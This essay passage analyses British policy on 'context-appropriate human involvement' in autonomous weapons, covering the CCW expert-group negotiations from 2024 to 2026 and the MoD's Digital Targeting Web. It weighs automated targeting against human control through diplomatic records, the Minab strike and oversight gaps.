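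Human Rights Watch also thought that the level of human judgement and control should determine whether a context is appropriate for the weapon, whereas the draft let the context determine the level of control. Suppose an officer wants to use a munition that nobody can recall, and can know very little about the streets it will search. If context sets the standard, the officer can argue that enemy jamming makes a low level of control appropriate, whereas Human Rights Watch's approach would rule out using the munition there.

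This is the best argument from these years against the UK's adjective, "context-appropriate". The UK had a partial answer, because it had told the House of Lords that context can also make the requirement stricter, as in a city. But the phrase sets no minimum, so a commander could still use context to loosen the requirement.

Human Rights Watch's other argument concerned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Supporters of these weapons used to say that armies could safely fire them at tanks in a desert, but armies then fired them into towns. This is a good reason to doubt promises about where armed forces will use a weapon. But the same doubt applies to any rule that depends on users' restraint, including one that requires meaningful human control.

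By March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) was urging states to keep everything in the draft that helped ensure meaningful human control, even though the draft used a different phrase. The campaign said nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control. It particularly welcomed measures to help users understand how a system functions, which it called a key component of the standard. Article 36 had treated the British phrase in much the same way in 2023.

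### Labour and the 42 states

Labour came to power in July 2024, and Article 36 published its briefing for the new ministers that month. In it, Minor credited the previous government with constructive contributions on how to maintain meaningful human control and with outlining elements of it that would be useful in a treaty. She cited the draft articles of 2023 as an example. She asked Labour to stop describing a treaty as a threat to British defence, arguing that a government that dismisses collective rule-making weakens respect for international law in general. She also reminded ministers that John Healey, the new Defence Secretary, had promised in 2021 that Labour would lead moves at the UN to negotiate arms controls for AI.

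That September, Keir Starmer, the Prime Minister, told the UN General Assembly that armed forces were using AI "without agreed rules". Parliamentarians then asked whether ministers supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that an MoD minister replied in October by citing the expert group's mandate and saying that the UK was working "constructively and proactively" to fulfil it. The minister did not say whether the government supported a treaty, but the reply was not openly hostile, as the previous government had been.

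On 5 September 2025, at the end of a session in Geneva, Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 countries, which did not include the UK. The countries said that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin. Article 36's list of the countries contains 39 parties to the CCW and three observers (Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand). Sixteen of the 42 are members of NATO, including France and Germany, although Article 36 counted 14.

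Article 36 found Britain's silence in September hard to reconcile with its insistence that the CCW was the right forum. In May 2025 the UK had helped lead a joint statement in New York calling the CCW the "best opportunity to make progress". Article 36 thought the statement's real purpose was to prevent states from discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere. It attributed the silence to officials' "knee-jerk anxiety" and a lack of political direction. This is an inference about motives, and the government gave no explanation.

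The wording can hardly have been the main obstacle. The text that the 42 states wanted to negotiate already contained the UK's adjective, omitted "meaningful", and was much closer to Britain's language than to the campaigners'. Article 36 still wanted the UK to support negotiations on it, even though it lacked a ban on weapons that target people, which the group considered critical.

The government's formal papers from this period show no dispute over wording either. *General exchange of views* (2024) and *General exchange of views* (2025), which the United Kingdom submitted to the CCW's annual meetings, both name characterisation and the application of IHL as key issues for the group, and neither mentions human control or judgement. In the 2025 paper, the government called the rolling text the "best opportunity" for the group to fulfil its mandate, but proposed using it for "further discussions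 and deliberations", whereas the 42 states wanted negotiations.

At home, ministers kept to the British phrase. In a Lords debate on AI and society on 5 June 2026, Baroness Helic, a Conservative peer, asked whether the government was committed to maintaining meaningful human control over lethal force and whether it supported international efforts to regulate or prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Langford's report of the debate in the *UK Defence Journal* includes her questions but no reply from the minister.

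### "Control and human judgment"

The qualifier "context-appropriate" was still in the draft in March 2026, when a Reuters story on ThePrint quoted it. It had been removed by the summer, and in its August paper the ICRC described paragraph 36 of the chair's draft report as requiring "human judgement and control". Under a separate paragraph, users were still to consider factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

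This answered part of Human Rights Watch's complaint by making context something people had to consider when exercising judgement, rather than part of the standard itself. The UK does not seem to have minded, and its delegate welcomed the separate paragraph at the final session, held from 31 August to 4 September.

By then, delegates were arguing about where to put the word "human". The chair had displayed new wording, "control and human judgment", followed by a sentence saying that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the delegates' responses.

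The UK supported the change. Portugal had said control must be inherently human, and the British delegate replied that human mechanisms were "only one facet of the broader set of controls" that compliance with IHL might require. She thought maintaining human judgement was critical. She also warned that focusing too narrowly on responsibility "at a single point in the lifecycle" could lead the group to overlook other kinds of governance and control.

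This is the clearest reason the UK has given for resisting the campaigners' word "control". On this reasoning, a human must make the judgement, but the weapon can be kept within it partly by technical means. For example, software might stop a munition from leaving a set area, or a timer might disarm it after ten minutes. These devices control the weapon without anyone acting at the moment they work. The "single point" was presumably the moment of use, which is the stage Article 36's test concerns.

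Pakistan reasonably replied that people choose the area, set the timer and decide what the weapon may attack, and "there is no other actor who would do these things". If the text referred to human judgement but only to "control", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, likewise asked states to use "human" with both nouns.

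The disagreement was partly about grammar. The sentence about direct and indirect control already allowed for timers and software limits, so the UK could have kept "human" in front of "control" without giving up either. Similarly, Greece accepted the new word order because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control.

Israel's delegate explained why it wanted the new word order, saying that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, suggests ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Israel wanted it to be clear that people could exercise judgement through design, operational parameters and the decision to activate the weapon. The UK did not make this argument, though its lifecycle approach gives it a similar interest.

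### One determination or several?

The chair's sentence allowed people to use either direct or indirect control "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use would comply with the law. This condition brought the draft closer to Article 36's test than the phrase itself did, because someone would have to make a decision about an attack and its effects.

Israel objected that states might read the condition as requiring a human determination "in each specific use", and asked the chair to remove it. Norway thought the condition suggested that one determination before activation was enough, which would not always be true. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan added that a commander could make the determination in good faith and then have no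 way to affect what the weapon did.

Norway built on an Irish proposal that people must also remain able to act on their judgements while the system operates. Singapore thought this was impossible for air defence, because a person has only seconds to respond to an incoming threat. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the point when the law requires one.

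That reply deals with missile defence, where circumstances rarely change enough in a few seconds to require a new judgement. But if an officer launched a munition over a town and lost contact with it, and children then came out of a school into the street, the law would require a new judgement and the officer could not act on it.

The UK proposed a middle position, in which the paragraph would connect human judgement to "measures of control" that put the judgement into effect. Its delegate based this on the proportionality rule in Article 57, and Japan supported the idea. The proposal improves on the British policy of 2022 by tying controls to a judgement about the effects of force, so good engineering alone would not be enough. It doesn't settle Norway's question, because an officer could make the judgement and set the measures before launch and have no further role.

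The ICRC's delegate said that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". The ICRC presented this requirement as existing law. Timers and software limits can satisfy it if they are tight enough. This distinction between controlling a weapon and controlling its effects may be more useful than any of the phrases. The words "specific attack" also restore the part of Article 36's phrase that had disappeared from everyone else's.

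### The measures behind the words

The draft also listed possible elements of control. Human Rights Watch described four main ones: oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on how the weapon operates, a rule that only a human can change its targets and mission, and a way to deactivate it. The limits covered scale, types of target, time, space and the number of engagements.

The chair then removed the number of engagements, on the grounds that "scale" included it. Several states and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway said that limiting the number of engagements before someone has to reauthorise the weapon is a very practical way to keep its actions in line with the commander's intent. This measure comes closest of all to Article 36's test, and by 2020 the UK had accepted it as one way to exercise control. At the final session, the UK's main statement on these paragraphs dealt with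 their structure and did not discuss the detail of the measures.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Israel called them practical tools that states may use where appropriate, and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. The ICRC argued that all of them were necessary, although the details would vary. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and that some measures only required users to be able to limit or deactivate the weapon. It warned that treating even these measures as optional would make them meaningless. The chair found an opening sentence that, according to Norway, made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

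The new word order was still in the text on 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report. According to United Nations transcripts, Turkey stated for the record that the references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. Turkey also said the text should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

The UK joined the consensus on a report that also describes what an autonomous weapon is. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the description, which covers weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention, resulting in loss of life. The chair recorded that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", although the MoD had objected in February 2024 to a definition based on what a weapon "can"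 do. The UK may have found the new description easier to accept because the chair called it a "working characterization", the kind of description the UK had preferred to a definition in 2023.

### The review conference of November 2026

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. By then, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. The decision was up to the review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. The campaigners' phrase was still in use outside the draft, and on 18 November the ICRC called on states to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

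Delegates spent the last days of the conference debating other wording. Løvold reports that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The term "framework protocol" appeared on Friday, though nobody seemed sure what it meant. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 the text no longer included either phrase.

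Løvold holds Russia and the United States responsible for the outcome and describes no British part in it. He thinks the mandate to "elaborate" an instrument has no clear content. The mandate therefore does not guarantee that whatever states write next will include either the UK's preferred word order or the campaigners' standard.

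## 2025 to 2026: British plans for automated targeting

Three days before the review conference opened in Geneva, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported on slides that the MoD had released under freedom of information law, which described targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The slides concerned the Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect the armed forces' sensors and weapons through shared software. Campaigners had complained since 2022 that "context-appropriate human involvement" could mean almost anything. The Web is a good test of that complaint because software may carry out most of the steps between detecting a target and hitting it.

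### From sensor to weapon

The MoD announced the Digital Targeting Web in May 2025. The following month, the government pledged more than £1 billion for it in the Strategic Defence Review, a plan for the future of the armed forces. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, says the MoD never intended the Web to be a single product. The government promised a first usable version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. The people running the programme want British forces to be able to find and strike targets "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030.

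According to POST, Parliament's science office, the Web has three kinds of component. Sensors, such as radars and drones, detect a possible threat. "Deciders" work out what it is and how to respond. "Effectors" carry out the response, such as a missile strike or a cyber-attack. POST calls the Web a decision support system for human operators and gives two hypothetical examples of its use.

In one example, a Royal Navy ship detects drones flying towards a British base on an island and shoots down some of them. Its data goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to destroy the rest. In the other, a ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The system alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system picks the best weapon within reach. The second example ends without anyone giving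 an order to fire, though a commander presumably would.

The Army's part of the Web, Project Asgard, is further along. Soldiers tested a prototype in Estonia during a NATO exercise in 2025. Rozouvan's *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* gives its sequence as sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect. AI helps to identify and rank targets and then suggests weapons for destroying them, before a person makes any decision.

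The system still only recommends a target. If an officer considers the recommendation and orders the strike, the system isn't an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and the British promise not to build fully autonomous weapons doesn't apply to it. But the network that carries a recommendation to the officer could also carry a firing order straight to the gun. Once the Web connects every sensor to every weapon, changing the software's permissions might be enough to let the system attack by itself, an even smaller step than the one the MoD described for drones in 2011.

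The 2022 policy is also hard to apply to the Web because it covers weapons that "identify, select and attack targets", and the Web could divide those tasks among several machines. One might identify the tank, another might select it, and an ordinary artillery piece might fire the shell. A lawyer who assessed each of them separately could conclude that no autonomous weapon was involved, even if no person had chosen the target. The policy makes sense here only if officials apply it to the whole chain.

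### What "human by exception" could mean

The armed forces use "targeting" to mean more than firing at things, which makes the slogan less alarming. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) explains that targeting starts well before any use of force and continues after it. Staff turn a commander's aims into a list of desired effects, collect intelligence, rank the targets, check them against lists of protected sites, match them to the available weapons, and assess the damage afterwards. Software could do most of this by default while a person still ordered every strike.

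That is the most reassuring reading of the slogan, and some of the programme probably is faster staff work. But that reading doesn't fit the second half of the slogan very well, because if somebody has to approve each strike, human decisions are a routine part of targeting, not an exception.

The phrase also describes an aim more than a working system. In November 2026 the Web was still under construction, and POST wrote that the UK does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human interference. The MoD had also not agreed internally on how much would change. One senior policymaker, quoted in UK Defence Journal's report on the paper by Tollast and colleagues, thought modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The slides are therefore stronger evidence of what some people in the programme want than of what ministers have approved.

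The designers may mean that software will handle ordinary cases and pass difficult ones to a person. This has some merit, but it works only if the software can tell which cases are difficult. According to Tollast and colleagues, British procedure already requires someone with the right authority to accept any risk to civilians. An officer who doesn't have to approve strikes on tanks in empty fields has more time to consider a tank parked next to a clinic.

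An American strike in February 2026 shows how that can go wrong. On the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* summarises an investigation by Bloomberg News, which relied partly on unnamed officials. The building had once been part of a military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years, and satellite pictures showed sports facilities and brightly painted walls. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Officials said that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information.

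The old records listed the school as a military building, so anyone relying on them would not have treated it as an exception. A system that calls in a human when something looks wrong doesn't help if the data it uses to judge that is mistaken. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and points out inconsistencies. This should catch some such errors, but it also gives staff another reason to assume that the software has checked the intelligence.

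It is hard to know how much AI was to blame. Palantir maintains that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, and Tollast and colleagues attribute the strike to human error. This uncertainty matters less to the argument about human control than it might seem. As far as anyone has reported, Maven recommended targets and people approved them, so the people involved in the Minab strike had formal control over the attack without knowing what they were attacking. Article 36's requirement of adequate information was meant to prevent this.

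### Four ways to strike a tank

How the MoD sets up the Web determines whether it could satisfy the British standard, or Article 36's requirements for information, positive action and accountability. The table below shows four ways to complete POST's example of the tank. The system recommends a target in the first two rows and attacks one in the last two.

| What happens once the drone confirms the tank | Context-appropriate human involvement | Article 36's three requirements |
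| --- | --- | --- |
| An officer studies the drone's pictures for two minutes and orders a gun to fire | Yes | Probably meets all three |
| An officer approves 60 such targets in an hour from a ranked list | Probably, since a person approves each strike | Positive action, but doubtful information |
| The gun fires after 30 seconds unless an officer stops it | Possibly, as real-time supervision | No positive action to start the attack |
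| The gun fires at once, because an officer has authorised strikes on any tank in one square kilometre of empty farmland for 20 minutes | Yes, through operational parameters | Possibly all three, if the officer knows the area well and the strikes count as one attack |

All four arrangements could plausibly satisfy the British wording, which supports the criticism that it leaves a great deal open. The MoD's ethical principles might rule out the second and third arrangements near a town, but the MoD has not published anything that would let an outsider, or a company bidding for a contract, determine whether they do.

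The second arrangement has a human in the loop for every strike, and a minister could truthfully tell Parliament so. But the officer has only one minute per target to take in the picture, the surroundings and the reason for the recommendation. The MoD itself warned in 2018 of the illusion of a human decision. Matthew Croft, writing for Drone Wars, fears that networks like this will leave soldiers with minutes at best, and seconds at worst, to decide whether to kill.

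By contrast, the officer in the last arrangement never sees the individual tank but may know far more about what will happen. Nobody lives in the square kilometre, the only vehicles there belong to the enemy, and the permission expires in 20 minutes. Article 36 accepts limits like these when they are tight enough. A system that only recommends targets can therefore do worse on the group's test than one that attacks by itself.

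The third and fourth arrangements could both fairly be called "autonomous by default". The third fails Article 36's test outright. Whether the fourth passes depends on its limits on area and time. If the area grew from one square kilometre to a whole front, and the time from 20 minutes to a week, nobody could claim to have judged the attacks in advance. Setting those limits would still count as a form of control under the 2022 policy.

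### The military case for speed

British officers have good reasons for wanting a faster system. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which tells companies what the programme needs, promises that sharing data will let the armed forces "act faster than our adversaries". Some targets have to be struck quickly. Tollast and colleagues distinguish deliberate targeting, which staff may prepare for weeks, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during an operation. If a headquarters takes two hours to approve a strike on a rocket launcher that drives away after firing, the launcher will be somewhere else and may have fired again.

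The other pressure is the number of targets. By some reports, US forces carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first 12 hours. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, whereas counter-terrorism campaigns might involve one planned operation every few weeks.

Neither argument is enough to justify "human by exception". If one person took ten minutes to check each target, checking 3,000 targets a day would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts, and an army in a major war could find that many. As for urgency, DE&S, the MoD's procurement organisation, reports that Asgard's system for soldiers on foot has cut decisions from hours to minutes. Much of that saving presumably comes from moving data and matching targets to weapons. If the whole process now takes ten minutes, an officer can spend two of them looking at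 the target and the strike will still be far quicker than before.

This reply doesn't cover missile salvos or an enemy who jams the network, and the MoD can make a reasonable case for automation in both situations. But these are exceptions, and a policy built around them would keep human control as the default and allow autonomy only in such cases.

UK Defence Journal quotes one of the programme team's strategic principles, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues think the team misunderstands what safeguards are for, since extra steps such as a legal review take time. They compare the principle to expecting friction to speed up a moving object.

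The comparison is a little unfair. A commander whose software can check a list of protected sites in a second will act sooner than one who has to phone a lawyer, so better safeguards can be faster than the old ones. But sometimes a safeguard has to stop a strike, and it can't do that without constraining tempo. Staff at Minab would have had to slow down to find out that the building was a school.

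Some practitioners who spoke to the researchers went further and doubted the need for rigorous safeguards at all. They argued that Britain's enemies do not feel bound by such rules, so following them is an unacceptable risk on the battlefield. IHL binds British forces whatever the enemy does, however understandable soldiers' concerns about a less scrupulous opponent may be. Ministers have also relied on IHL since 2013 as their main reason for thinking a treaty unnecessary, and that reason becomes weaker if people in the system regard the existing law as a handicap.

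Drone Wars makes a different argument against speed. A force that strikes 1,000 targets a day with a 1% error rate makes ten mistakes a day. The arithmetic is right, but Drone Wars goes too far in concluding that AI will inevitably cause more civilian casualties. That depends on how far the error rate falls as the number of strikes rises. A force that struck ten times as many targets would need to cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the number of mistakes the same. Nobody has shown that AI can do this, and the Iranian campaign is not encouraging. UK Defence Journal cites the RUSI paper's figure of more than 2,000 civilian deaths.

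### Who makes the decision

Tollast and colleagues also expect authority over strikes to move down the chain of command. Ministers and senior officials were closely involved in individual operations during counter-terrorism campaigns. But with hundreds of strikes a day, the researchers argue, mid-level and even junior commanders will have to authorise most of them, and ministers will bear the political consequences of actions they did not control.

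This still leaves the decision to a human, and a lieutenant may know the ground much better than a Defence Secretary, so it should not be treated as a step towards autonomous weapons. Article 36 wants legal judgement at the most local level possible, which puts it closer on this point to the researchers than to the ministers who liked to approve each operation themselves. The danger is that authority passes to a junior officer who has too many targets to consider and leaves the choice to the software.

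The researchers recommend that if ministers can't accept more delegation, they should at least be "more precise in the parameters they set out for targeting". Campaigners have wanted the same precision since 2013. Tollast and colleagues also call for "clear frameworks for meaningful human control and accountability" in automated targeting. They think these frameworks need developing even though they are hardly hostile to the armed forces or the arms industry. Four technology and defence companies, including Thales and Leonardo, supported the project.

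### Oversight

Critics doubt that anyone can enforce a standard. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, links concerns about human control to secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. The charge of secrecy has some support. Drone Wars lists 26 military AI programmes and reports that the MoD refused to give any details of three, all belonging to the RAF.

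Drone Wars also reports that a new MoD body, Taskforce RAID, has £100 million to speed up the adoption of AI, along with exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". It says the MoD has replaced its AI ethics panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and criticises the change as experts "apparently being preferred to ethics".

The exemptions may be less serious than they sound. "Financial and procedural controls" could mean rules about tendering and budgets, and needn't include legal reviews or the safety requirements in JSP 936, the MoD's rulebook on AI. The loss of the panel is harder to assess, because it had never been much of a check on policy for autonomous weapons. A group of experts might do better if it publishes its advice and includes people who study ethics. But it is odd to remove "ethics" from the advisory body's name when the Lords committee had wanted the MoD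 to get more advice on the ethics of these weapons.

A more serious gap is the MoD's failure to record civilian harm after strikes, which Overton (2026) criticises in *Autonomous military targeting*. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, found that UK Defence has no formal system for tracking such harm or formal procedures for investigating it. The arrangements from Iraq and Afghanistan are no longer used.

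This undermines the MoD's own account of human control, under which the controls on a weapon can vary as long as the effect is lawful and ethical. That approach depends on knowing what the effect was. If nobody records which strikes killed civilians, the MoD can't tell whether a 30-second veto works as well as a two-minute look at the target, or notice that a system keeps making the same mistake. Article 36's third requirement, that people answer for the outcome of an attack, also depends on knowing the outcome.

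### Ministers reconsider the 2022 policy

In 2026 ministers began to re-examine the policy itself. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, advances in drone warfare had led some officials to push to make human involvement optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain needed the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required". In the Greek newspaper To Vima's summary of the interview, his reason was that adversaries would not follow the same rules.

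The Financial Times described the existing rule as requiring humans to always choose the targets. That is stricter than the 2022 policy, which lets weapons select their own targets within set parameters. Ministers could let a machine make a targeting decision in exceptional circumstances without changing the policy's wording.

There are a few possible explanations for reopening the policy anyway. Officials may have been applying it more strictly in private than its text requires, in which case the critics have underestimated it. They may want public backing for weapons that the text allows but voters would not expect. Or "optional" may be meant literally, and some officials want to be free to use weapons with neither supervision nor meaningful limits. That would need a new policy, because in 2022 the MoD called weapons without context-appropriate human involvement "not acceptable".

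Carns's own formula probably falls short of that. Somebody would have to decide when to take the human out of the loop, and presumably where and for how long. By the reasoning James Cartlidge applied to the Phalanx gun in 2023, an officer who switches the Digital Targeting Web to automatic would also count as involved, and everything it then strikes would be under human control in the government's sense. Under Article 36's test, the officer would still need to know what the system was about to hit.
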